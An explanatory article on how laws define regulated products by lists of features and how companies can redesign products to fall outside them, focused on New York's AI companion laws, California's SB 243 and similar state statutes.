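# Legal definitions of AI products by their features, and how products are designed around them

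## How a definition built from features works, and when a product can leave it

Laws that regulate products have to define which products they cover. Many recent statutes on artificial intelligence, social media and consumer credit use a feature-based definition, which covers a product if it has certain functions or technical properties, such as a memory of past conversations, a role in a hiring decision or a given data-transfer speed. Some companies change their products until the definition no longer fits. Such a change is called a design-around if it is lawful. Car makers, seed companies and taxpayers were using design-arounds long before anyone regulated AI, and most of the theory comes from those older fields.

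A statute that defines products by their features first sets its scope, then imposes duties on the makers of products within it. The duties may be heavy (audits, warnings, licences), but a company whose product falls outside the scope has none of these duties under that law, whatever harm the product does. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) separates four questions of scope: what a law regulates, whom it binds, where it applies and when. Feature lists concern what the law regulates, which lawyers call its material scope.

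### The parts of a definition

Each item on the list is an element. A conjunctive test ("A and B and C") covers a product only if every element is present, while a disjunctive test ("A or B or C") requires only one. An element expressed as a number is a threshold. An exclusion is a clause that exempts a product from the law even though it meets the main definition.

The United Kingdom's tax on sugary drinks has all of these. Under *Soft drinks industry levy* (2017), Part 2 of the *Finance Act 2017*, a packaged drink meets the sugar condition if it contains at least 5 grams of sugars per 100 millilitres and either contains added sugar ingredients or belongs to one other category that the Act names. The "either/or" is disjunctive, the "and" is conjunctive, and the 5 grams are a threshold. The exclusions include substitutes for milk and alcohol, and milk-based drinks (those with at least 75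 millilitres of milk per 100 millilitres).

The producer of a lemonade with 6 grams of sugar can therefore avoid the levy by removing a little over a gram, or by replacing the added sugar with fruit juice if the drink does not belong to the other category. A producer willing to sell something quite different could add milk until it makes up three quarters of the drink. According to the government's guide, *Check if your drink is liable for the Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, the levy since April 2026 has been £2.08 per ten litres for a drink with 5 grams of sugar and nothing for a drink with 4.9 grams.

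### The cost of leaving and the cost of complying

A company can respond to such a law by removing features or by complying. Let rᵢ be the cost of removing feature i, including the engineering work and the lost revenue from customers who wanted it, and let K be the cost of keeping the product as it is and complying. Under a conjunctive test, the company needs to remove only the feature that is cheapest to remove, so it redesigns whenever the smallest rᵢ is below K. Under a disjunctive test, it has to remove every listed feature the product has, which costs roughly r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ. The sum is approximate because removing one feature may make the next cheaper to remove, and because the company can withdraw the product instead, which caps its loss at the profit the product earns.

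A product might have three features that the definition lists, which would cost $0.4 million, $3 million and $5 million to remove. The first might be a convenience that few customers use, and the third might be the reason customers buy the product.

| Test in the statute | Compliance cost K | Cheapest way out | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three features required | $1m | $0.4m | Removes the cheapest feature and saves $0.6m |
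| Any one feature is enough | $1m | $8.4m | Complies |
| All three features required | $0.3m | $0.4m | Complies |
| Any one feature is enough | $0.3m | $8.4m | Complies |

With K at $1 million, the choice between "and" and "or" determines whether the law binds this company. With K at $0.3 million, the wording makes no difference, because obeying costs less than dropping even the least valuable feature. A legislature can keep products within a definition they could otherwise avoid by making the duties cheap to follow, although cheap duties may also achieve less.

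Real statutes often mix the two forms. Under "A and (B or C)", leaving the definition costs either r_A or r_B + r_C, whichever is less. If A is the $3 million feature, leaving costs $3 million, and a company facing a $1 million compliance bill stays in. If A is the $0.4 million feature, the company leaves. Drafters who want to keep products within a definition should therefore worry most about any single required feature that is cheap to remove. New York's first AI companion law required three features together, so this concern applied to each of them.

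When a definition uses a threshold, how hard it is to leave depends on how far the product is from the line. *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation* (Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod, 2017) models this for consumption taxes where the amount due jumps as a product crosses a legal line, a jump it calls a notch. In the model, buyers whose preferred product is a little above the line switch to one exactly on it, while buyers with a strong taste for the taxed characteristic stay above it and pay the tax. Products therefore cluster at the edge of the lower-taxed category. When the United States put an excise tax on arrow shafts of 18 inches or more, manufacturers made arrows of 17.9 inches. When Chile taxed cars far more heavily than panel trucks, the market soon offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered seats in the back. The Chilean buyer gave up very little, so the r for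 that redesign was small.

### What harm remains

Whether a design-around should concern the public depends on residual harm, which is harm of the kind the law targets that the product still does after the redesign. Suppose the product in the table does 100 units of harm now, would do 60 if the company complied, and would do 95 if the company dropped the $0.4 million feature instead. Compared with complying, dropping the feature saves the company $0.6 million, but the public loses 35 units of protection. The law would then have cost the company money and taken a feature away from customers while reducing harm by only 5 units.

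By contrast, producers who cut sugar to escape the sugar levy served its purpose, because sugar was itself the source of the harm. *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025), the British government's consultation response, credited the levy with removing almost half the sugar from shop-bought soft drinks. The exclusion for milk-based drinks lacks this merit, since producers can keep the sugar in a sweetened milkshake and owe nothing. The 2025 consultation covered the treatment of those drinks and a proposal to lower the threshold to 4 grams.

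A redesign can also make things worse. *Perverse Innovation* (Burk, 2015) describes how seed producers in Europe avoided strict rules on genetically modified crops, which applied to plants altered by recombinant DNA techniques. The producers instead exposed seeds to radiation or mutagenic chemicals and selected the useful mutants. This method causes many random genetic changes, while the regulated one makes a few targeted changes. Some of the resulting varieties had to come off the market because they had raised levels of natural toxins such as cyanide. Burk also thought there was little scientific evidence for the public's fears about modified crops. The comparison is therefore relevant only if the concern is unknown genetic change, in which case the producers switched to the riskier method.

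### Ignoring the law, and redesigns that fail

A company can also keep selling the product unchanged without complying, and risk a fine. The expected cost is the probability of a fine multiplied by its size. A 2 percent chance of a $5 million fine costs $0.1 million on average, less than leaving the definition or complying in any row of the table.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cited estimates that complying with the European Union's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17 percent to development costs. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue for prohibited practices, and are lower for other breaches. If the fine would be €35 million, a company can expect to save money by not spending €400,000 on compliance only if it thinks the chance of being fined is below about 1.1 percent. Yew and colleagues argue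 that the cost of compliance gives firms a reason to escape the Act's duties, and that the heavy fines give them a reason to stay within the letter of the law while doing so.

Redesigning a product also carries legal risks. The blog post *Dan Burk on Perverse Innovation* (2016) describes how Chrysler successfully shaped its PT Cruiser to count as a light truck under American environmental rules. It also describes how the file-sharing service Grokster and the television service Aereo designed their technology to get around copyright law and failed. If a company sees a 20 percent chance of losing in court, at a cost of $5 million, its design-around has an additional expected cost of $1 million. The $0.4 million removal then has an expected cost of $1.4 million, so complying for $1 million is cheaper.

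Legislatures can raise that risk on purpose with an anti-avoidance clause, which lets a court or regulator disregard steps taken to escape the law. Burk suggested borrowing from patent law, where competitors may freely invent around a patent, but swapping one of its elements for a known substitute still counts as infringement under the doctrine of equivalents. A similar test for regulation would still cover a product with a trivial substitution but exempt a real innovation.

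### Why legislatures list features anyway

The alternatives also have drawbacks. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "less than 5 grams of sugar", from standards, such as "no unhealthy amount of sugar". *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the economic costs of the two. A rule's content is set before people act, whereas a judge or agency sets a standard's content afterwards, when applying it. Rules usually cost more to create. Standards cost more to apply, because each person has to work out what they require and each tribunal has to work it out again. A rule is therefore the better choice when many people will have to apply it many times. People are also more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily find out what it requires.

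When a law defines a product by a list of features, companies can tell whether the law will cover a product before they spend money on it. The law is also easier to enforce, because an inspector can apply the 5-gram line with a laboratory result but would need experts and time to judge healthiness. Officials have less room to favour one company or punish another. Gillitzer and colleagues add that definitions by characteristics classify new goods automatically, so lawmakers need not amend the statute for each one. An outcome-based rule, which attaches duties or liability to harm, foreseeable risk or a measured result, is harder to design around but lacks some of these advantages.

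Kaplow also separated the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be. A rule can be detailed, and a longer list of features can follow the law's purpose more closely if someone does the extra drafting.

A list of features can be judged against six requirements that Schuett drew from EU and American legal principles and from good drafting practice. A definition must not be over-inclusive, covering cases that need no regulation, or under-inclusive, missing cases that do. It must be precise and understandable, and it should be practicable and flexible enough to survive technical change. Existing definitions of AI met these requirements poorly. Many of them include game-playing programs that threaten nobody, and those that rely on "intelligence" are vague because there is no agreement on what intelligence is. Schuett advised lawmakers to drop the term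 and define scope by technical approach, application and capability, preferably in combination. A capability-based definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its maker markets it for. The article's sample regulation applies to facial recognition systems that are used for law enforcement and based on supervised learning, which is training on labelled examples.

That sample is a conjunctive test, which covers a system only if every element is present. Each further element excludes more harmless systems, but it also gives manufacturers another feature they could remove to avoid the rule, so it can make the definition easier to escape but never harder. A supplier who trained an equally good face-matcher by another method would fall outside the sample regulation, even though the police would use the product as before. The training method is easy to identify as the weak element here,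 since Schuett concedes that no single technical approach accounts for the relevant risks, but a weak element will be harder to spot in a statute with five or six elements.

### Avoision

Lawyers call lawful escape from a rule "avoidance" and unlawful escape "evasion". Leo Katz, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called what lies between them "avoision". The Kirkus review of *Ill-Gotten Gains* quotes his description of such acts as "hovering in the limbo between legitimate avoidance and illegitimate evasion". One of Katz's cases, described in the Boston Fed's *From Our Bookshelf* (1999), concerns a shoemaker who wants to give his son $1,000 a year and deduct it from his taxes. Gifts are not deductible, so on a lawyer's advice he gives his son $10,000 and borrows it back, then pays the $1,000 a year as interest on the loan.

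Yew and colleagues turned the idea into three tests for AI law. The conduct must stay within the letter of the law, run contrary to its intent, and make more economic sense than complying. In the terms used above, the cheapest way out of the definition costs less than K, and the residual harm stays high. A lemonade maker who halves the sugar passes the first and third tests but fails the second, so the conduct doesn't qualify.

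Katz rejects what he calls the mismatch theory, the view most people hold that loopholes come from imperfect drafting. In the blog post *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong*, he points out that devout people work around religious commandments, for instance by hiring a gentile to turn on a light on the Sabbath, without thinking that God drafted the commandment badly.

*Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it* (Katz and Sandroni, 2022) models a legal system as a function that takes a person's available options and returns the legal ones. Someone under deadly attack may not kill the attacker if they can escape. Without an escape route, killing becomes legal, so a person who wants to kill has a reason to remove the route first. Restating a result of the economist Amartya Sen, the paper shows that a legal system can prevent people from circumventing it by adding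 or removing options only if it ranks every conceivable option on one scale and permits just the highest-ranked of those available.

They argue that no real system does that. The law lets a person choose between suffering severe pain and joining in a robbery, and between suffering severe pain and losing a treasured manuscript, but it does not let the person join the robbery to save the manuscript. The first two judgments treat the robbery, the pain and the loss of the manuscript as equally acceptable, while the third treats losing the manuscript as more acceptable than joining the robbery. By this argument, rules against evasion have the same problem and could not end circumvention even if officials enforced them perfectly.

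The proof gives good reason not to expect a statute without loopholes, but it explains less about feature lists. Congress drew a line at 18 inches, and an arrow of 17.9 inches does the same job. The arrow makers used this mismatch between wording and purpose, and did not rearrange anybody's options. Katz plays down mismatches of this kind, but better wording can close them.

### Four kinds of evidence

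Yew and colleagues found little documentation of avoision under the EU AI Act by mid-2025, so they used precedents from other fields to show that their predictions were plausible. Because so little is documented, it helps to distinguish four things that commentators tend to call loopholes.

A documented redesign is a product change that evidence links to the legal definition. The best evidence combines versions from before and after the change with the company's own explanation. Timing alone is weak evidence, because companies drop features for many reasons.

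In non-compliance or self-classification as exempt, the company leaves the product unchanged. It either ignores the law or decides for itself that the definition does not apply. To outsiders, this can look the same as a successful redesign because no audit or notice appears in either case. Only examining the product itself can distinguish them.

A company that wins an exclusion by lobbying doesn't have to change its product, because the statute changes instead. Yew and colleagues leave lobbying out of their taxonomy, although they mention that Workday, which sells recruiting software, was proposing policies that would cover AI only where it is a "controlling" factor in a "consequential decision". The cost model has to treat lobbying separately, because the company spends its money on the statute's wording and one success can exempt a whole industry.

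The last kind is a loophole that exists only as an argument. A lawyer or scholar has shown that a product could leave the definition, but nobody has shown that one did. Many of the strategies in *Red Teaming AI Policy* are of this kind. One is to place a human reviewer over an AI system so that the system arguably no longer acts with any autonomy. Such arguments are evidence of what a definition's wording allows, but companies may never act on them, either because the feature is worth more to them than compliance costs or because no general counsel will approve the risk.

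## New York's AI companion law: from three required features to twelve prohibited ones

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use as a friend, a partner or someone to confide in. New York was the first American state to regulate them. Its legislature passed the rules with the state budget in May 2025, and they took effect on 5 November 2025 as Article 47 of the General Business Law. Less than a year later the state enacted Article 48, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

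Article 47 imposes duties on a chatbot's operator (the business that provides it to users) only if the chatbot has three features. Article 48, by contrast, covers nearly every chatbot built on generative AI, and it prohibits each of twelve features separately when the user is a minor or someone whose age the operator has not checked.

### The three features

The New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" with a user by doing three things. It retains the user's preferences and information from earlier conversations to personalise the exchange and keep the user engaged. It asks unprompted emotional questions that go beyond a direct response. It also keeps up a dialogue about matters personal to the user. The word "and" joins the three elements, so a system must do all three to meet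 the definition.

The section also excludes three kinds of system: those a business uses only for customer service, those it uses only for internal purposes, and those "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance. Because of the word "primarily", an office assistant can remain exempt even if some customers use it as a confidant.

AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces the full text of the law, which gives operators two duties. They must have a protocol for detecting when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, and for referring that user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. They must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though not more than once a day) and at least every three hours during a continuing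 interaction. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* that these duties protect users of every age and that operators do not have to file reports.

In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, Assemblymember Alex Bores said the notices are meant to interrupt users' growing attachment to chatbots. People begin to treat the software as a person, he said, even when they know they are talking to software.

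### Three products under Article 47

Three hypothetical products show the limits of the definition. The first, the full companion, is an app sold as a virtual friend. It remembers that a user's parents are divorcing, opens the next day's conversation by asking how she is coping, and discusses the divorce with her for weeks. Article 47 covers it because it has every listed feature and its maker plainly designed it to simulate a friendship.

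The trimmed companion is the same app after the company has removed the unprompted emotional questions. It still remembers the user's divorce and will discuss it for as long as she likes. Read literally, Article 47 no longer covers the app, so the operator does not have to provide the notices or the crisis protocol. The company may not even have to remove every emotional question, because the definition counts only those that go beyond a direct response to a prompt. If the user writes that she had a terrible night, the company can argue that "What happened?" is a direct response. The app could then ask such questions as long as she brings up her feelings first. She could become just as attached to it as to the original, so the residual harm is high.

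The general assistant is a chatbot that people buy to write emails and code. It has a memory, and some users tell it that they are lonely. Its maker can claim the exclusion for efficiency tools without changing the product, and can also say that it never designed the product to simulate a relationship. Under the previous section's cost model, the company spends nothing to fall outside the definition.

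In a survey by the research organisation RAND, 19.2 percent of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed (reported in Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). The survey's examples included general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, so the figure doesn't separate the two kinds of product. It still makes an exemption based on marketing hard to defend.

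### Whether companies would leave, and whether any did

A court might still apply the law to a companion that lacks one of the three listed features. The phrase "designed to simulate" refers to what the company was trying to build, and a judge who reads statutes in light of their purpose could decide that removing one feature doesn't change that. However, the definition covers systems that simulate a relationship "by" three listed means, so the judge would have to treat one of them as optional. Article 47 has no anti-avoidance clause that would permit this.

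A purposive reading would work better against superficial removals of a feature. If the company moved the emotional questions from the chat window to phone notifications, a court could easily find that the system still asked them. The same reading might favour the company in the case of the general assistant, because the company can say that it set out to build a tool.

The duties may also be so light that companies have little reason to avoid them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advised companies to decide first whether their system was an AI companion, and then to plan their notices and how they would detect suicidal messages. It noted that vendors sell detection products and that some companies already showed crisis resources to users. For those companies, complying with Article 47 requires little more than displaying a notice.

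Unprompted questions, however, may help bring users back. If complying costs $100,000 a year and the questions earn $1 million, the company keeps the questions and complies. Ignoring the law is also risky, because the maximum penalty for a full year is nearly $5.5 million. A company that saves $100,000 by not complying comes out ahead on average only if its chance of paying that penalty is below about 1.8 percent. The calculation changes if the notices work as Bores hoped, because users who become less attached may also spend less. It doesn't apply to the general assistant, whose maker has no feature to give up.

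A company could argue that removing a feature takes its product outside Article 47's definition, but no documented case of such a redesign has come to light. Neither the law firms' guides to the article nor the lobbying papers on its successor name one. There is no known enforcement action either. Governor Kathy Hochul sent AI companies an open letter about the law in November 2025, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025). The following May, a memo from the state's main business lobby, The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, said the attorney general had not yet had an opportunity to enforce the law. Operators file no reports, so a quiet redesign could have gone unnoticed.

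### The twelve features

In January 2026, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the bill that became Article 48. She developed it with the attorney general's office and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. Hochul signed the final version, S9051B, on 28 October.

Its supporters thought a law about purpose-built companions missed much of the danger. Common Sense Media's fact sheet *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) argued that general-purpose chatbots can do the same harm and have even more young users. It added that children who move from schoolwork to personal topics are more likely to take the replies as advice from a trusted friend. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026), Bores cited the death of Adam Raine,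 a teenager whose parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, encouraged his suicide. No court has yet tested the allegation.

The final text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" to what users write or say. Formally, a system is still covered only if it has all of these features. A company could avoid the definition by selling a character that recites prewritten lines, but the product would lack most of what customers pay for.

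An operator may not offer a minor "one or more" design features that, at any point in an interaction, do any of the following:

- suggest that the chatbot is human or alive, or that it has human emotions
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- present outputs as its own opinions, or make emotional appeals
- flatter the user or behave sycophantically
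- raise the user's emotions without a prompt
- use health information or personal matters that the user shared more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session
- deceive minors about its being a machine without feelings
- simulate companionship or deceive minors in some other way that the attorney general has identified by regulation
- promote or assist suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or unlawful or abusive use of drugs or alcohol
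- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professionals and trusted adults
- pursue engagement at the expense of the chatbot's safety guardrails
- produce or facilitate sexually explicit material

Two of the three features that used to bring a chatbot under Article 47, memory of personal matters and unprompted emotional questions, are now prohibited. A company could avoid every duty under the old law by removing either feature, but it must now comply with all twelve prohibitions. The third feature, sustained dialogue about personal matters, is not prohibited. A chatbot may still discuss a divorce with a child at length if it does not claim friendship, offer opinions or break another of the rules.

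### Users, exclusions and company structure

An operator may offer the twelve features to a user only if the user is not a "covered minor" and the operator has used an approved method to establish this. A covered minor is someone the operator actually knows to be under 18. The Business Council complained that this knowledge standard contradicts the general duty to check ages. In practice the two conditions complement each other, because an operator that avoids finding out a user's age has not made the required check. However, if a 16-year-old passes an approved check by mistake, the operator appears to have satisfied both conditions, so the law's protection depends on how accurate the checks are.

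Regulations under Article 48 and under Article 45, the state's law on addictive feeds, will set the approved methods for checking a user's age. Until those regulations are in force, a method must reasonably guard against circumvention, and an operator may take a user's word only if the user claims to be a minor. Operators must offer several methods, including at least one that either does not rely on government identification or lets the user stay anonymous to the operator.

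Article 48 also narrows the exclusions. A chatbot for customer service, or for efficiency, research or technical assistance, is exempt only if the operator provides it solely for that purpose and it is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". Tools for a business's internal use do not have to meet the off-topic condition. How a product is marketed no longer affects whether it is exempt. A general assistant could qualify only by restricting the topics it responds to, a much bigger change for its maker than new marketing. Under a strict reading, a technical support bot that answered a suicidal message with a hotline number would fail the off-topic condition, though an attorney general seems very unlikely to bring that case.

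The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, repayment of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. The statute doesn't define what counts as one violation. The operator of a chatbot with 1,000 underage users could face up to $25 million in penalties if each affected child counts as one violation, or a practically unlimited amount if each message does.

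A company might try to limit that exposure by putting its chatbot in a subsidiary with little money. The state could then win $10 million from a subsidiary that has $50,000 in the bank, while the parent company holds the revenue. A court must hold the affiliated companies jointly and severally liable if they took steps in arranging their structure to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and the structure hinders recovery of what the law allows. The state can then collect the whole sum from any of them.

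This anti-avoidance clause is narrow because it covers the arrangement of companies, not the design of products. If a company changes a feature so that it no longer fits any of the twelve descriptions, a court cannot use the clause to disregard the change. The attorney general can add the changed feature to the list if it simulates companionship or deceives minors. The Business Council objected that this power leaves companies with requirements that constantly change.

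### The three products under Article 48

| Product | Article 47, users of any age | Article 48, minors and users of unchecked age |
|---|---|---|
| Full companion | Covered: notices and crisis protocol | Covered: several features unlawful |
| Trimmed companion | Outside on a literal reading | Covered: memory and simulated friendship still unlawful |
| General assistant | Exempt as an efficiency tool | Covered on the plain wording: must drop the listed features or check ages |

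The operator of the full companion must either check that its users are adults or remove most of the features that make the app a companion. Leaving out the questions makes almost no difference for the trimmed companion, because it still uses what a child told it last week and still presents itself as the child's friend.

The general assistant's legal status changes the most, from exempt to covered. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) presents this as a reading of the text, because no court or regulation has confirmed it. The wording leaves little room for another reading, though, since an assistant that answers questions on any subject gives adaptive responses and cannot meet the off-topic condition.

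Article 48 gives adults no equivalent protection and leaves Article 47 in force, including its conjunctive test and the weak element in that test. An adult who confides in the trimmed companion therefore still has no right under either law to the notices or the crisis protocol.

### Memory, flattery and harmless products

Article 48 restricts the use of personal information but not its storage. A chatbot can use information for twelve hours after the user shares it or until that session ends, whichever comes first. In *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) pointed out that the statute does not define a session. A company can therefore gain hours of use by changing a technical setting. If it ends the session when the child closes the app, the chatbot must stop using the information within minutes. If it treats the whole day as one session, the chatbot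 can use at 7 p.m. what the child said at 8 a.m., though not at 9 p.m.

The limit can also do harm. Brinsa relates an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The law may prevent the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn the child. An operator might solve this by letting parents enter allergies in the account settings, because the restriction applies only to information "acquired from the user". The text also leaves open whether a parent who does this is a user.

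The rule on flattery became stricter between the first draft and the last. The January bill (New York State Senate, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, 2026) prohibited outputs that put flattery above the user's safety, while the final text prohibits flattery and sycophancy altogether. A company could have defended almost any compliment as harmless under the January bill, but the final text may prohibit even harmless compliments. Popular AI (*New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, 2026) asked whether "That's a smart question" would now be unlawful. The Future of Privacy Forum raised the same doubt about a chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that", which many adults would want a child to hear after a painful disclosure.

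It is also unclear how often a chatbot must produce a bad output before its operator breaks the law. The phrase "at any point" suggests that once is enough. An operator could reply that the law prohibits design features, and that a single flattering sentence from a system trained not to flatter is a failure of the design rather than a feature of it. Both readings are plausible, and under the first, even a careful company could owe a penalty.

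Industry groups argue that these uncertainties will mainly affect useful products. CCIA's *Veto Request on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026), a letter from a trade association for technology companies, asked Hochul to reject the bill. The letter, which quoted some wording from earlier drafts, warned that the bill would effectively eliminate both AI tutoring with adaptive personalisation and special education tools that motivate pupils through emotional engagement. It also predicted that minors would move to companion apps run from abroad.

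The claim about personalisation seems too strong. The memory limit applies to health, well-being and personal matters, and a record of which fractions a pupil got wrong is probably none of these. Other rules pose a greater risk to tutoring products. A chatbot that introduces itself as "your tutor" is arguably stating that it has a professional relationship with the pupil. The Business Council gives the example of a chatbot telling a pupil "I think you did a great job", which may be both an opinion and a compliment. The final law has no exemption for education.

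The final law dropped some provisions that the critics had opposed. The January bill would have barred chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me", which the Business Council said would make it unlawful for a shopping assistant to say "I found three options for you". It would also have let injured users sue for punitive damages. These changes are consistent with successful lobbying but do not prove it.

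Supporters regard the law's breadth as its main strength. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called it "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Levy also quoted Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who saw the law as part of a shift from requiring disclosures and crisis protocols to regulating design. She questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general could settle much of this question by regulation. The answer matters most for praise and memory, which can comfort a child or deepen the child's dependence.

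A legal challenge may come first. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law's vague wording raises free speech concerns under the First Amendment. As of early November 2026, Brinsa described a lawsuit as only a possibility, and Bot Mutiny had found no regulation, enforcement action or court decision under Article 48. The wording may also change before anyone tests it. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* explains that New York governors can use "chapter amendments" to revise a law after the legislature has adjourned. Bot Mutiny noted that one news report put the start date at 1 June 2027, although the signed text gives 1 January.

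## Companion chatbot laws in California and other states: capability tests and exclusions

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers a chatbot that can meet a user's social needs, whereas New York's Article 47 covers one that does three listed things. By September 2026, ten more states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Some cover almost any product that holds a conversation but exempt long lists of products, and at least two states exempt chatbots inside other apps.

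### Meeting a user's social needs

The statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that users can talk to in ordinary language, that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". This capability includes "exhibiting anthropomorphic features" (human traits such as a personality) and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions.

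Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human, and must maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

The companion app from the previous section, whose maker removed its unprompted emotional questions, falls outside Article 47 on a literal reading. SB 243 still covers it because a lonely user can confide in it every night. If the company next removed the app's memory, whether SB 243 still applied would depend on the word "including" in the law's definition. If the word introduces examples, a chatbot without memory can still qualify by meeting a user's social needs in one long conversation. Future of Privacy Forum's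 *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) instead lists human traits and a lasting relationship as parts of the definition. On that reading, the company could argue that SB 243 doesn't cover the app because a chatbot without memory cannot sustain a relationship.

Switching memory off by default would probably not be enough, because the system could still remember users who switch it back on. The company would have to remove the ability altogether, and a companion app that can't remember users between conversations loses much of what customers pay for. In the cost model, even the cheapest way for a companion app to fall outside SB 243 is therefore expensive, whereas a few lines of prompting may be enough to fall outside Article 47.

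A capability test also covers products that nobody built as companions, because a language model built for customer service can often hold personal conversations too. Before the governor signed California's bill, Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* (2025) warned that the bill might cover shopping assistants that remember preferences, banks' financial wellness bots and "study buddy" chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum also expected uncertainty about general-purpose tools. It gave the example of a customer who keeps returning to the same service bot, which might count as a sustained relationship.

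Crowell & Moring suggested that companies consider limiting what a chatbot can do, or clearly document that its primary purpose is customer service or technical support. Limiting the chatbot could take a shopping assistant outside the definition at little expense, and little harm would remain because customers could no longer use it as a confidant. Documentation alone doesn't change the product, and it fits the statute badly because the relevant exclusion covers bots "used only for" the listed purposes, while a bot with a primary purpose can have other uses. The firm's advice shows that lawyers were considering ways to design around the law before it existed, but not that any client did so.

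### What would qualify for California's exclusions

The exclusion Crowell & Moring had in mind covers customer service, a business's operational purposes, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research, and technical assistance. Unlike the equivalent exclusion in Article 47, it does not depend on how a product is marketed, so calling a general assistant a productivity tool shouldn't be enough to exclude it if people also use it for companionship.

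The statute doesn't specify whose use counts. A retailer might install a bot solely to handle returns, and a customer might tell it about a bereavement. The bot is exempt if the retailer's use counts, but that conversation could end the exemption if the customer's use does. A filter that steers customers back to their orders would satisfy either reading, and it would change what the product does.

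A video game chatbot is exempt from SB 243 if it is limited to replies related to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a dialogue on unrelated topics. A companion app could not qualify merely by calling itself a game. A dating game is a harder case because its subject is a relationship, so a character's declarations of love are related to the game. If the developer blocked the forbidden topics, the game would arguably be exempt even though players could still become attached to the character. This loophole is theoretical, but it would leave the developer with no duty under SB 243 to refer a suicidal player to a crisis line.

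The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Amendment to S.B. No. 1297* (2026) added an exclusion similar to California's, but for a game chatbot that "does not discuss" the sensitive topics rather than one that "cannot discuss" them. California's wording calls for a technical block, while an Idaho developer might argue that its chatbot qualifies as long as the topics never come up.

California's last exclusion is for a stand-alone device that works as a speaker and voice-activated assistant. The device must not sustain a relationship across interactions or generate outputs "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user". Moving a companion chatbot from a phone to a speaker would therefore not exempt it unless the company also removed the companionship. Conditions added to an exclusion, unlike those added to a definition, make the law harder to avoid. California may have made this exclusion too narrow,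 because even an ordinary smart speaker can elicit an emotional response by telling a good joke.

### Capability, behaviour and intent

Gluck and Fryc (2026) compared state and federal proposals in *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, a paper for the Future of Privacy Forum, and found three main ways to define a companion chatbot. A capability-based definition, for which they cite SB 243, covers a system that can simulate social interaction, however its maker markets it. A behaviour-based definition, for which they cite New York's Article 47, depends on what the chatbot does in conversation. An intent-based definition, for which they cite the GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, depends on whether the developer designed or marketed the system to simulate an interpersonal or emotional relationship.

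An intent-based definition may be the easiest of these to avoid, because a company can rewrite its advertising and design documents without changing the product. It could sell a virtual girlfriend as a partner for conversation practice. The words "designed or marketed" limit this tactic, since either is enough to meet the definition, and internal emails or the model's instructions may show what the company intended to build. The maker of a general assistant may not have to change anything, as under Article 47.

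Actual statutes can combine these approaches, as Article 47 does with its list of behaviours and its "designed to simulate" wording.

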